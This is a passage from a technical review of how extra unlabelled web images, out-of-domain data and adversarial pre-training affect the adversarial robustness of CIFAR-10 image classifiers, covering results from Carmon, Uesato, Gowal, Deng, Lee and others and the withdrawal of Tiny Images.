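Uesato and colleagues' network did worse when trained with 500,000 web images than with 200,000. Under the MultiTargeted attack, the network trained with 500,000 also did worse than TRADES trained without any web images. Carmon and colleagues, however, got their best result with 500,000.

Uesato and colleagues blame the quality of the larger set, which they say has significantly more images from outside the CIFAR-10 distribution. This is plausible, because they had so few deer and frog images to choose from that they had to fill the 50,000 places in those classes with every image above the 50% threshold and then with repeats.

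Carmon and colleagues compare the two papers in an appendix. They list differences in the robust loss, network size, batch size and image selection that could explain the drop, though they don't discuss the drop itself. Two differences in image selection matter here. Without a search-word filter, Carmon and colleagues could look for deer among all 65.8 million candidates. Their classifier could also assign an image to a "none of these" class, whereas a ten-class classifier has to spread its probability over the ten classes even for a picture of a teapot.

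Still, irrelevant images are probably not the whole explanation. The share of correct answers that survived the MultiTargeted attack was 62.1% with 200,000 images and 62.5% with 500,000, so predictions were as stable as before and the entire loss was in clean accuracy. Carmon and colleagues found no such loss when they tested purely irrelevant images, as described below. Wrong labels on near-misses, repeated images and underfitting could all lower clean accuracy. Uesato and colleagues trained their deeper networks only on the 200,000 images, so it is unknown whether a 106-layer network would have avoided this loss with 500,000.

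Later work at DeepMind, with Uesato and Kohli again among the researchers, suggests that the number itself was not the problem. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, trained more than 150 robust networks to find out which choices matter. For one experiment they made new selections from Tiny Images, following Carmon and colleagues' process with a different classifier. Training used fixed pseudo-labels, and the test combined attacks from AutoAttack with MultiTargeted:

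| Extra web images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 50.8% |
| 200,000, new selection | 91.0% | 57.3% |
| 500,000, new selection | 90.7% | 59.1% |
| 1,000,000, new selection | 91.0% | 58.9% |
| 500,000, Carmon and colleagues' selection | 90.9% | 58.4% |

Here 500,000 images were clearly better than 200,000, and clean accuracy barely changed. Using a different classifier to pick the images added 0.7 points by itself.

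Gowal and colleagues conclude that a million images are too many, because the later ones are less likely to show a CIFAR-10 class. This conclusion rests on a difference of only 0.2 points, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied by about as much. In a separate experiment, they gave the million images a larger share of each training batch, and robust accuracy rose by 1.3 points, to about 60.2%. This is higher than any figure in the table, though they don't report the same adjustment for their own set of 500,000. It is safer to conclude that returns had become small by half a million images than that adding more lowered accuracy.

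### How relevant the images have to be

Uesato and colleagues measured how much robust accuracy is lost when the unlabelled images come from the web instead of CIFAR-10. They kept 4,000 labels and added 32,000 unlabelled images, either from the CIFAR-10 training set or from their web selection of 200,000. Robust accuracy under the 20-step attack was 54.1% with CIFAR-10's own images and 48.6% with web images, compared with about 32.5% with neither. The web images therefore gave about three quarters of the gain that CIFAR-10's own images gave.

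Moving to web images lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points, nearly as much as losing three quarters of the labels. When Uesato and colleagues kept CIFAR-10's own unlabelled images but cut the labels from 4,000 to 1,000, robust accuracy fell to 47.7%. The web images were also carefully chosen, using a classifier trained on the full labelled CIFAR-10 set to rank them, so someone with only 4,000 labels would probably end up with worse ones.

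Carmon and colleagues went further and diluted their selection on purpose. They drew 500,000 random Tiny Images, which rarely show any CIFAR-10 class, and mixed them with the selected ones in different proportions, always keeping the total at 500,000. They used a smaller network that had 52.1% robust accuracy without extra images. The gain grew steadily with the share of selected images:

- With random images only, adversarial training gained almost nothing, but it lost nothing either.
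- With half the images relevant, there was still a noticeable gain.
- With 80% relevant, the result was close to that of the undiluted set.

The Gaussian model predicts the mild loss at 80%, where the learner needs about 1.6 times as many images in total to get the same result. Its prediction for useless data is too pessimistic, at least for adversarial training. The model's final average uses only pseudo-labelled points, whereas the real networks also train on the 50,000 labelled images, which presumably limits the damage from useless data.

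Stability training, the version with random noise and a provable guarantee, was more sensitive to irrelevant images. When none or only 20% of the extra images were relevant, its certified accuracy fell below that of training without them. Anyone who wants a certificate therefore has more reason to filter carefully.

### How many images it takes

Carmon and colleagues trained on random subsets of their 500,000 images to vary the amount of data without changing its quality. Training on 100,000 images gave about half the gain of training on all 500,000. They suspect that the benefit levels off at around 500,000 for their network and computing budget, and that another 7 points would take a very large amount of data.

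They rightly avoid reading a trend into this. Adversarial training with 40,000 extra images did worse than the baseline with none. They think this is because they hadn't adjusted their training settings for small sets, but the settings could equally have hurt the results with larger sets. They also couldn't test much larger sets, because Tiny Images doesn't hold many more than 500,000 relevant images if the classes are to stay balanced.

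The new selections by Gowal and colleagues give slightly different results because their smaller sets contain the highest-ranked images instead of a random sample. Their best 200,000 images gave 78% of the gain from 500,000. When web images are added in order of rank, each further batch is less new and less relevant, so some of the levelling-off is due to the pool of images rather than the model being trained.

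### Training conditions

Extra images can only help if the network trains on them often enough and has enough capacity to learn from them. Gowal and colleagues varied these conditions one at a time, mostly using the 500,000 images from Carmon and colleagues.

**Share of each batch.** Carmon and colleagues filled half of every batch with web images. Gowal and colleagues tried other shares:

| Share of web images in each batch | Robust accuracy |
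|---|---|
| 0% | 50.8% |
| 10% | 51.8% |
| 30% | 56.6% |
| 50% | 58.4% |
| 70% | 59.4% |
| 90% | 58.1% |

The best share of web images in training was 70%, both for this set and for their own set of a million. At 70%, training uses each labelled image about four times as often as each web image. At 90%, it uses them almost equally often, and the result is only 1.3 points worse. Too few web images did much more harm than too many, which suggests that the selected images are close to CIFAR-10 in quality.

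**Length of training.** Robust accuracy peaked at 200 epochs without extra images and at 400 with web images, then fell by 1.4 points at 800. An epoch here means as many images as CIFAR-10's training set holds. The web images raised robust accuracy by 3.3 points when both networks trained for 100 epochs, and by 7.6 points when each trained for its best length. Comparing the networks only after the same short training would therefore make the extra data look much less useful than it is.

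**Size of the network.** Carmon and colleagues expected larger networks to be crucial for getting more out of more data. In Gowal and colleagues' experiments, larger networks were indeed more robust, but by about the same amount with and without web images:

| Layers and relative width | No extra images | 500,000 web images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 layers, width 10 | 50.8% | 58.4% | 7.6 points |
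| 28 layers, width 20 | 51.8% | 59.9% | 8.1 points |
| 34 layers, width 20 | 52.9% | 60.9% | 8.0 points |
| 46 layers, width 20 | 53.2% | 61.1% | 7.9 points |

Even the smallest of these networks is wider than the ones Uesato and colleagues used, which may be why these networks show no sign of the underfitting they saw. Above some minimum size, larger networks and extra data seem to improve robustness independently. Depth helped more than width. A network with 46 layers and width 15 beat one with 28 layers and width 20, although both took about five hours to train.

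Moving a little probability from each pseudo-label to the other classes did not help at any strength tested, although it should make wrong labels less harmful. This method softens every label by the same amount, unlike the labeller's soft labels, which vary by image.

Gowal and colleagues then combined what had worked: the TRADES loss, a 70% share of web images, a network with 70 layers and width 16, a smoother activation function, and a running average of the network's weights during training. This combination reached 65.9% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 91.1% clean accuracy. The previous best robust accuracy was Carmon and colleagues' 59.5%. With a network the same size as theirs, the new method reached 62.8%, so about half of the improvement came from the larger network. Using Carmon and colleagues' images instead of the new selection lowered the final result by 0.8 points.

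The same recipe without any web images reached 57.2%, better than Uesato and colleagues' best network with 200,000 of them. Better training now provided part of the gain that had earlier come from extra data, but web images still added 8.7 points. They also added 6.9 points on CIFAR-100, and 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2-bounded attacks.

### Choosing a small subset

Adversarial training usually takes two to four times as many epochs to reach the best network with half a million extra images as with labelled images alone, according to *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*. The paper, accepted for a 2026 conference, examines how few of the extra images are needed.

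Finding the subset of a given size that yields the most robust network is impractical, because checking a single subset requires a full run of adversarial training. The paper therefore uses a rule of thumb and favours images near the boundary between two classes. An attacker can move these across the boundary with a small change, which isn't possible for images far from it, so the network has most to learn from them.

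The simplest of its three methods takes the images on which the classifier is least confident. The other two group images by the similarity of their *latent* representations, the lists of numbers the network computes just before choosing a class, and use the groups to locate the region where the network is most uncertain. One uses k-means, which assigns each image to the nearest of several centres, and the other uses a mixture of Gaussians, which allows an image to belong partly to several groups. All three methods also keep some images from far inside the classes, so that the network doesn't overfit to borderline cases.

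Selecting images by k-means worked best. It gave nearly the same robust accuracy as the full set with a fifth to a tenth of the extra images, and cut total running time to between a third and a quarter. Carmon and colleagues got only half the gain from a random fifth of their extra images, so the choice of images seems to matter a great deal, though the two experiments differ too much to compare directly.

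This advice is compatible with the 2019 papers, which kept the images with the highest confidence, because the two rules apply at different stages. In the raw pool, low confidence usually means that a picture shows none of the ten classes. After a first filter has removed most of those pictures, a low-confidence image is more likely to show something like a cat that looks a bit like a dog. Borderline images will also include more wrong pseudo-labels and more irrelevant pictures that the first filter missed, which is another reason to mix in clear cases.

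### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

In the summer of 2020, the creators of Tiny Images took it offline. Lero, an Irish software research centre, attributes the decision to work by Abeba Birhane, one of its doctoral researchers, who had found racist and misogynistic labels in the collection. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that nearly 2,000 images were labelled with a racial slur, and that the collection included pornographic pictures taken without consent.

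In a statement that The Next Web (2020) reprinted, the creators traced the problem to the automated collection, which had taken its search words from a dictionary database without checking them. They added that people would struggle to recognise offensive content in pictures this small, and that there were too many for a manual inspection to be reliable. Automatic gathering and tiny pictures had made the collection easy to build but also made it impractical to clean. Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist sexist vulgar labels* reports that the creators said it would not return, and asked researchers to stop using it and delete their copies.

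Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues had published their selected images, so others could still repeat the training. Gowal and colleagues, whose paper appeared that October, used Carmon and colleagues' set and new selections from the full collection. But a researcher who honours the request can't repeat the selection, try a better filter or search the pool again for copies of test images. These steps matter, because a different classifier changed the result by 0.7 points and incomplete removal of copies changed it by up to 2. CIFAR-10 remains the standard test, although it is part of the same collection. For extra images, researchers have since turned to other sources, including a new web collection called Cheap-10 and images from generative models.

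An uninspected pool may also contain images that someone planted to corrupt the models trained on them.

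## Unlabelled images from a different domain

Pictures from a search engine differ from CIFAR-10 in lighting, framing and background even when they show the same classes. Such images are *out-of-domain*, meaning they come from a different distribution from the task's labelled images. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2021), Zhun Deng, Linjun Zhang and colleagues worked out how large this difference can be before self-training stops helping. They also tried self-training with Cheap-10, a set of 500,000 pictures they gathered from Bing within hours.

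### A model with non-linear features

In the two-Gaussian model, the inputs themselves are Gaussian and the classifier is linear. Deng and colleagues make the Gaussian a hidden seed z, which a function ρ turns into an input:

$$x = \rho(yz), \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \sigma^2 I)$$

The label y is again +1 or −1 with equal probability. The function ρ can be a neural network, and common image generators do work this way, by passing Gaussian noise through a network. The classifier has the form

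$$f_{w,b}(x) = \mathrm{sign}\big(w^\top(\vartheta(x) - b)\big)$$

Here ϑ computes d features of the input, w holds one weight per feature, and b is a point midway between the two classes. Both ρ and ϑ must be Lipschitz, which means that a small change in the input changes the output at most proportionately. This limits how far an attack on the pixels can move the features.

The model is less general than it looks because its classifier is still linear in the features. The function ϑ is fixed in advance, and the learner estimates only w and b. A deep network also has to learn its features, and its Lipschitz constant can be so large that the limit on the attack is of little use.

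The earlier results also hold in this model. If the noise is at most of order $d^{1/4}$ and d is large, two labelled examples are enough for a clean error of 1%, one to estimate w and one to estimate b. A low robust error requires at least about $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples.

Self-training again uses pseudo-labels from a first classifier, but the learner now averages the features within each pseudo-class, then sets w to half the difference of the two averages and b to half their sum. Averaging each class separately accounts for the possibility that one class is more common than the other in the new domain.

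### How much shift self-training tolerates

Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the mean features of the two classes in the labelled domain, and μ̃₁ and μ̃₂ those in the unlabelled domain. The distance between the domains is

$$d_\nu = \frac{\max_{k=1,2}\,\|\mu_k-\tilde\mu_k\|}{\|\tilde\mu_1-\tilde\mu_2\|}$$

$d_\nu$ measures how far each class has moved, as a fraction of the gap between the two unlabelled classes. If the classes are 10 units apart in the unlabelled domain and each lies 2 units from its counterpart, $d_\nu$ is 0.2.

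The main theorem says that self-training reaches a robust error of at most 1% if $d_\nu$ is below a certain constant, d is large, and the number of unlabelled inputs is at least of order

$$\tilde n \gtrsim \varepsilon^2\sqrt d\,\log d$$

The number of labels needed does not depend on d or ε. Out-of-domain inputs therefore close the gap between ordinary and robust learning almost as efficiently as in-domain ones, with only an extra factor of log d. The theorem specifies only that the constant for $d_\nu$ is at most 1/4, so it does not guarantee that the result holds for every shift below 1/4.

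There is a geometric reason why 1/4 is a natural limit. The final boundary lies about midway between the unlabelled class means, so its distance from each is about half the gap between them. If each labelled class mean is within a quarter of this gap of its unlabelled counterpart, it is still at least about a quarter of the gap from the boundary. At $d_\nu = 1/2$, a shift towards the boundary can put a labelled class mean on it.

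The theorem also assumes that both classes are reasonably common in the unlabelled data and that extreme feature values are no more frequent than under a normal distribution. Deng and colleagues relax the second assumption, but then need more unlabelled data.

A practitioner can't check the condition directly, because computing $d_\nu$ requires the class means in the unlabelled domain, and these require labels. The paper relates $d_\nu$ to better-known distances between distributions, such as the Wasserstein distance (roughly, how far one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other), but it compares the domains class by class, which also requires labels.

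### The worst case

Self-training can provably fail when the unlabelled data come from a distant domain. For some domains with $d_\nu$ of at least 1/2, it ends with a robust error of at least 49%, hardly better than guessing.

The proof in the appendix does not quite establish this. It takes unlabelled classes that differ in a direction v perpendicular to μ, the direction that separates the labelled classes. The first classifier uses only an input's component along μ, so its pseudo-labels carry no information about the two unlabelled classes. But each pseudo-label does depend on the input's noise along μ, so averaging gives weights that again point along μ, and these work well for the original task. The proof's 49% is the error on inputs centred on v, which belong to the unlabelled domain, whereas the theorem is about the labelled one.

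The conclusion does hold if the example is changed slightly, so that the unlabelled classes differ moderately along μ and enormously along v. The first classifier then labels most inputs correctly, but the average points almost entirely along v. That direction is useless for the original task, so the error on that task approaches 50%. Something similar could happen with photographs if nearly all the ships in a web collection were on a white studio background and nearly all the trucks were on roads. The network could then learn the background even though the pseudo-labels were correct.

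### Can shifted data beat in-domain data?

Deng and colleagues also give a case where out-of-domain data seem to work better than in-domain data. The labelled classes have means ±μ, where every coordinate of μ is 2ε. The unlabelled classes have means ±μ̃, where every coordinate of μ̃ is ε. By their theorem, the robust error with out-of-domain data is at most the robust error with in-domain data as d and the number of unlabelled inputs grow.

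In this example $d_\nu$ is exactly 1/2, so the positive theorem doesn't apply, and the domain belongs to the family for which the negative theorem shows that error can reach 49%. The two results are compatible because the negative one concerns only the worst member of that family. Here μ and μ̃ are parallel, so the shift changes the length of the mean but not its direction, and the predictions of a linear classifier centred between the classes depend only on direction. The distance $d_\nu$ doesn't distinguish between changes of length and changes of direction, although only changes of direction are harmful.

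For the same reason, the example shows no real advantage. With enough data, both kinds of unlabelled input lead to the same weights and hence the same error, which goes to zero under the theorem's conditions. The inequality is not strict, and in this example it becomes an equality in the limit. With limited data, the shifted classes should give a noisier estimate of the direction, since their signal is half as strong and the noise is the same. In the paper's simulations, however, shifted data gave lower robust error at every budget tried. The direction of the weights cannot explain this if the means are parallel, though errors in estimating the midpoint b might.

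The mechanism in the proof can give shifted data a real advantage over in-domain data when the coordinates of μ differ. An attacker can reduce every coordinate by ε, so the best robust weights are proportional to μ with ε subtracted from each coordinate (for coordinates above ε). The averaging learner arrives at μ itself when trained on in-domain data, but it arrives at the robust optimum when trained on shifted data whose means are smaller by exactly ε.

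For example, let half the coordinates of μ be 2ε and the other half ε. The attacker can cancel the weaker half completely, so the best robust classifier ignores it. If the number of coordinates and the noise are such that this classifier has a robust error of 2.3%, then with unlimited data:

| Data for the final average | Weights on strong and weak coordinates | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| In-domain | 2 and 1 | 3.7% |
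| Shifted, all means smaller by ε | 1 and 0 | 2.3% |
| In-domain, subtracting ε from each estimated mean | 1 and 0 | 2.3% |

The shifted data give the better result here, with a $d_\nu$ of about 0.71. But the last row shows that a learner given the attacker's budget can get the same result from in-domain data. The shifted data have an advantage only because the averaging learner doesn't account for the attack. Deng and colleagues describe the shifted data as a form of regularisation, which is consistent with this explanation. Adversarial training already accounts for the attack, so the theorem gives little reason to expect web images to beat real CIFAR-10 images in practice. In Uesato and colleagues' experiment, CIFAR-10's own unlabelled images were better by 5.5 points.

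### Distant domains with the same useful features

Even when a domain is too different for pseudo-labels to be useful, its images can show which features matter. Ears, eyes and body shape help classify cats by breed, and they also help with dogs, though their importance differs. Deng and colleagues model this by letting the classes differ in only m of the d coordinates. These m coordinates are the same in both domains, but the sizes and signs of the differences can vary between domains.

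Their procedure makes no use of pseudo-labels from the first classifier:

1. Fit two clusters to the unlabelled data with a version of expectation-maximisation that favours solutions in which few coordinates differ.
2. Record the coordinates in which the two clusters differ.
3. Delete all other coordinates from the labelled data.
4. Train on the labelled data alone, by averaging.

The number of labels needed for a low robust error falls from order √d to order √m, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10,000 coordinates, of which m = 100 matter, that is a tenfold reduction. The deleted coordinates carry only noise, and an attacker can exploit any weight that a learner puts on them.

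This saves fewer labels than self-training on a nearby domain, where the number needed doesn't grow with dimension. It also requires the useful coordinates to stand out clearly in the unlabelled data. In simulations with 100 coordinates, 10 of them useful, the procedure had lower robust error than plain self-training at every budget tested. Individual pixels don't divide into useful and useless ones this way, so applying the idea to photographs would first require a suitable set of features, and the paper doesn't attempt this.

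### Cheap-10 and the other experiments

To build Cheap-10, Deng and colleagues wrote 50 search phrases for each CIFAR-10 class. For animals they used breeds, colours and typical adjectives, such as "Scottish Fold cat", and for vehicles they used makes and types, such as "Tanker ship". Each phrase returned about 1,000 pictures, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels. Unlike Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues, who had used a classifier to filter Tiny Images, they did not filter the results with one.

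A network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 68% of the pictures to the class whose search had returned them. The other 32% include both network errors and pictures that do not match the search phrase, so the share of wrong pseudo-labels is unknown. That share is probably well above the one in Carmon and colleagues' collection, since the same kind of network is about 96% accurate on CIFAR-10 itself.

The training procedure was robust self-training, run with Carmon and colleagues' code and the same network design. The results can therefore stand next to those from Tiny Images, all under PGD attacks at 8/255:

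| Extra images | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| None, same design with early stopping | 54.1% |
| None, published TRADES network | 55.4% |
| 500,000 from Bing (Cheap-10) | 58.8% |
| 500,000 from Tiny Images | 62.5% |

Cheap-10 improved on the early-stopped network by 4.7 points, just over half the 8.4-point gain from Tiny Images. Deng and colleagues call their results comparable to earlier work with Tiny Images, but their direct comparison is with TRADES and adversarial pre-training (57.4%), both of which Cheap-10 beats. The gain from Cheap-10 shrinks to perhaps 2 points when measured against Rice and colleagues' better early-stopped network, which reached 57.7% under a slightly weaker attack.

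The missing filter is an obvious possible explanation for the 3.7-point difference between the two collections. Carmon and colleagues kept only the candidates that looked most like CIFAR-10, less than 1% of the total, while Deng and colleagues kept everything. The style of the pictures may matter too. CIFAR-10 was drawn from Tiny Images, so even a perfectly filtered Cheap-10 might do slightly worse. Filtering Cheap-10 with Carmon and colleagues' eleven-class network would separate the two explanations.

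Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with CINIC-10 as the labelled set, which has about 260,000 images of CIFAR-10's classes, taken from ImageNet. The predictions of a network trained on CINIC-10 matched the search class for 75% of Cheap-10's images. Adding Cheap-10 raised robust accuracy again, although CINIC-10 is already five times the size of CIFAR-10.

On SVHN they controlled the shift themselves by adding Gaussian noise at four strengths to the 531,000 extra digits, which are very similar to the main set, before training. The perturbation budget was 4/255. The extra images improved robust accuracy, but the improvement shrank as the noise grew. This agrees with the general message of the theory but doesn't test $d_\nu$, because random noise leaves the mean of each class unchanged in pixel space and only increases the spread around it. A closer test would move the means, for instance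 by changing the colours of each class differently.

With stability training and randomised smoothing, Cheap-10 also raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 across the range of ℓ2 radii, and noisy extra digits did the same on SVHN.

### Why confidence stops indicating a correct label

Filtering by confidence is the usual remedy for a mixed collection of unlabelled images. *C-Score* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in ordinary semi-supervised learning, this works less well when the collection contains classes the network has never seen. The paper tests only clean accuracy, not accuracy under adversarial attack.

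A ten-class network has no "none of these" output, so high confidence means only that one class fits an image much better than the other nine, not that it fits well. A leopard looks far more like a cat than like a truck or a ship, so the network may classify it as a cat with high confidence. Confidence is a fair guide to correctness when every unlabelled image belongs to one of the ten classes, but not for images from other classes that resemble one of the ten.

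The experiments used 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images and a pool of 50,000 unlabelled ones, to which Chen and colleagues added images from other datasets. The number of CIFAR-10 images stayed the same throughout, so the foreign images did not displace any. They trained with FixMatch, which uses an unlabelled image only if the network's confidence in its label exceeds a threshold. When foreign images made up half of the pool, the results were:

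| Source of the foreign images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (objects and animals of other classes) | 62.5% |
| STL-10 (similar photographs) | 63.4% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 67.8% |
| Pure random noise | 69.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 70.5% |

Results typically varied by 2 to 6 points across five runs of the same set-up, so only the losses from the two similar datasets are clear. FlexMatch, a variant that sets a separate threshold for each class, lost 14.9 points with CIFAR-100. When unrelated material (SVHN or random noise) made up 10% of the pool, average accuracy was higher than with none, but the difference was within the normal variation.

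It is less clear how the similar images lower accuracy. Towards the end of training, a CIFAR-100 image was only about 2% as likely to pass FixMatch's threshold as a CIFAR-10 image. With equal numbers of both in the pool, about 98% of the accepted images were from CIFAR-10, yet accuracy still fell by nearly 9 points. Part of the drop came from dilution, since each training batch held half as many CIFAR-10 images as before. But random noise dilutes the batches just as much and lowered accuracy by only about 2 points. Perhaps more CIFAR-100 images passed the threshold early on, when the network had learned little, and the errors they caused persisted.

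A problem can also have little effect on accuracy. When SVHN images made up half of the pool, accuracy fell by less than a percentage point, but the network's predictions on the unlabelled images became heavily concentrated on a few classes. Chen and colleagues recommend monitoring this concentration during training. This requires no labels, so one could do the same in robust self-training.

Robust self-training applies no such threshold during training, which leaves it more exposed. It is safer in other respects, because its labeller for CIFAR-10 learns from 50,000 labels instead of 40, and Carmon and colleagues gave their selecting network an eleventh class for foreign images. They found no harm to adversarial training from random Tiny Images, but most of those images are unlike any CIFAR-10 class. Nobody in this line of work seems to have tested adversarial training on a pool full of images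 that resemble the CIFAR-10 classes without belonging to them, which Chen and colleagues' results suggest would be harder.

### Giving foreign images no class

If an image belongs to none of the classes, any pseudo-label is wrong. Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, therefore train the network to give such images the same probability for every class, 10% each on CIFAR-10. They call the method out-of-distribution data augmented training (OAT). Its adversarial version minimises

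$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x_o}\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x_o+\delta, t_{\mathrm{unif}})$$

where $x_o$ is a foreign image, $t_{\mathrm{unif}}$ is the uniform target and λ sets the weight of the foreign images. The attack on a foreign image tries to make the network confident of some class, whichever it is.

The method relies on the distinction between *robust* and *non-robust* features. A robust feature, such as the outline of an animal, is closely tied to the class and hard to change within the budget. A non-robust feature, such as a faint texture, is weakly tied to the class and easy to reverse. A network trained on too little data relies on many non-robust features. A picture of a kitchen contains no animal outline, but it may contain the same faint textures. Training the network to favour no class for the kitchen picture teaches it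 to ignore those textures.

Lee and colleagues support this with a two-class logistic regression on fixed features. They assume that foreign images have the same non-robust features as the task's images but lack the robust one. Let η be the strength of the non-robust features and a the distance by which an attack can move a feature. Training on foreign images with a target of one half gives an average gradient of about (η + a)/2 on each non-robust weight, which pushes the weight towards zero. The average gradient on the robust weight is about a/2 if that weight is already positive. The robust weight therefore shrinks too, but more slowly, so λ must not be too large and training on the labelled images has to restore what is lost.

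The assumption that different domains share features is plausible but unproven. It rests partly on earlier work in which perturbations learned from paintings, cartoons or medical images also fooled classifiers for ordinary photographs.

For CIFAR-10, the foreign images came from Tiny Images, by way of an eleven-class network like Carmon and colleagues'. This time, Lee and colleagues kept the million images that the network most confidently placed in the "not CIFAR-10" class, the very images that Carmon and colleagues tried to avoid. A second test used ten ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels, with foreign images from the other 990. The CW attack in the table maximises the margin by which a wrong class beats the right one, instead of the ordinary loss:

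| Labelled set and training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 87.5% | 49.9% | 50.8% | 48.3% |
| ... with foreign images | 86.6% | 56.8% | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 85.2% | 55.7% | 54.0% | 52.8% |
| ... with foreign images | 86.8% | 59.7% | 55.7% | 54.6% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, adversarial training | 82.8% | 48.8% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
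| ... with foreign images | 81.9% | 59.0% | 54.7% | 53.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the out-of-domain images improved adversarial training by nearly 7 points under PGD but only 1.7 under AutoAttack, so the PGD gain is mostly an effect of the attack. The AutoAttack gain is probably real, because it appears with both training methods, and on CIFAR-100 the gains under AutoAttack were 2.6 and 0.9 points. On the ten-class ImageNet set, which has fewer than 10,000 training images, the gain was 5.5 points. The baselines are fair, because Lee and colleagues chose the best network from the later part of each run, with or without out-of-domain images, and used the same batch size and number of steps for all runs on the same labelled set.

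Giving the out-of-domain images more weight widens the gap between robust accuracy under the two attacks. As the weight λ rose from 1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 57.5% to 59.5%, but accuracy under a 20-step CW attack fell from 52.7% to 51.2%. Lee and colleagues suggest that out-of-domain images contain few of the features that the more selective CW attack exploits. Alternatively, training for uniform predictions may make the network less confident in general, which could weaken the signal that PGD follows without making the predictions harder to change.

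Images from a different domain can help even if they aren't photographs of similar things. Pictures of house numbers, Simpsons characters and fashion products each added about 3 points on CIFAR-10 under PGD and 0.6 to 1.1 under CW. For the ten ImageNet classes, photographs of places helped more (7.3 points under CW) than computer-rendered objects without backgrounds (4.9 points). Lee and colleagues infer that visually complex images contain more of the non-robust features that the network should unlearn. They acknowledge that nobody can yet predict how well a given collection will work without trying it.

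Relevant images help more when they are available. From pseudo-labelled images, a model can learn robust features as well as learn to suppress non-robust ones, and the gains on CIFAR-10 were several times larger. Adding out-of-domain images to robust self-training raised robust accuracy further. Where there are no relevant images, CutMix is a fair baseline, since it pastes patches of training images into one another and needs no extra data. Adversarial training with CutMix reached 49.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 50.0% for OAT.

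In a follow-up, *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training*, Lee and Lee (2022) also try to get robust features from other datasets. Their method trains on the main task and an auxiliary dataset together, and their classes need not match. They report that earlier methods can lower performance on the main task when the datasets differ too much. To prevent this, they use the network's confidence to decide how each auxiliary image contributes.

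### Keeping the boundary out of crowded regions

Saberi, Movasaghinia and colleagues (2023), in *Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization*, use unlabelled inputs only to find where the data are dense. Under the cluster assumption, each class forms a cluster, so a good boundary runs through the sparse region between clusters. One can check whether a boundary does this without knowing which cluster is which class.

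Their objective adds a penalty on n unlabelled inputs x′ to the robust loss on m labelled ones:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \phi_\gamma(x_i, y_i) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n \phi_{\gamma'}\big(x'_j, h_\theta(x'_j)\big), \qquad \phi_\gamma(x,y) = \sup_z\big\{\ell(z,y) - \gamma\, c(z,x)\big\}$$

The attacker may move an input x to any point z, with a penalty of γ times the cost c of the move. The label of an unlabelled input is the model's current prediction, $h_\theta(x')$, which changes during training.

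Suppose ℓ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and the cost is the distance moved. An unlabelled input at distance r from the boundary then has a penalty of max(0, 1 − γ′r). Only inputs within 1/γ′ of the boundary add to the total penalty, which is smallest when few inputs lie that close. The method therefore resembles the consistency training that Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10. In those experiments, fixed pseudo-labels worked better than consistency training when there were many unlabelled images.

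For two Gaussian classes, Saberi and colleagues bound how far the robust loss can exceed that of the best linear classifier. Leaving out constants and the terms for the level of certainty, the bound is

$$\gamma\sqrt{\frac dm\left(s\,(\|\mu\|^2+\sigma^2) + \sqrt{\frac dn}\right)} + \sqrt{\frac1m}$$

where s is the size of the shift between the domains. More unlabelled data shrink the term √(d/n), but the term with s stays. A shift therefore puts a floor under the bound that only more labels can lower.

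The bound is better than the standard one for labelled data alone if s is at most of order d/m and n is at least of order m²/d. With more labels, a guaranteed benefit therefore requires a closer domain and more unlabelled data. To make the number of labels independent of the dimension, as in Deng and colleagues' theorem, s has to be of order 1/d or less and n of order d³ or more. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 pixel values, d³ is about 29 billion. These conditions are sufficient but may be much stricter than necessary. Unlike Deng and colleagues' theorem, the result doesn't assume that the classes are well separated.

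The attacker here also differs in that it can spread a total budget unevenly over the data, as in Najafi and colleagues' work, instead of changing every image by up to ε.

In simulations with 200 dimensions, 10 labelled points gave 59% accuracy. Adding 10,000 unlabelled points raised this to 82% when they came from the same distribution, and to 81% when the class means were shifted by half their length. This shift corresponds to a $d_\nu$ between 0.17 and 0.5, depending on its direction. Training on 10,000 labelled points gave 83%.

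Saberi and colleagues then classified microscope images of colon tissue as normal or tumour, using labelled colon images and unlabelled images of lymph nodes. With 50 labels, adding 3,000 lymph-node images raised accuracy from 82% to 87%. With 300 labels, adding 8,000 raised it from 87% to 90%, compared with 94% when using 32,000 labels. The experiments include no attacks and measure only clean accuracy, so the part of the theory that concerns robustness has no experimental support yet.

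## Adversarial pre-training on another dataset

Images from another domain can also have their own labels. ImageNet's labels, for example, are correct but were made for a different task from CIFAR-10's. In 2019, Hendrycks and colleagues tested whether robustness learned on ImageNet transfers to CIFAR-10.

### From ImageNet to CIFAR-10

Their experiment answered He, Girshick and Dollár, who had argued in 2018 that pre-training only speeds up convergence. In object detection, networks that started from random weights caught up with pre-trained ones if they trained for long enough, even with a tenth of the data. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this for clean accuracy but not for robustness. Their method, *adversarial pre-training*, has four steps:

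1. Shrink the ImageNet photographs to 32 by 32 pixels.
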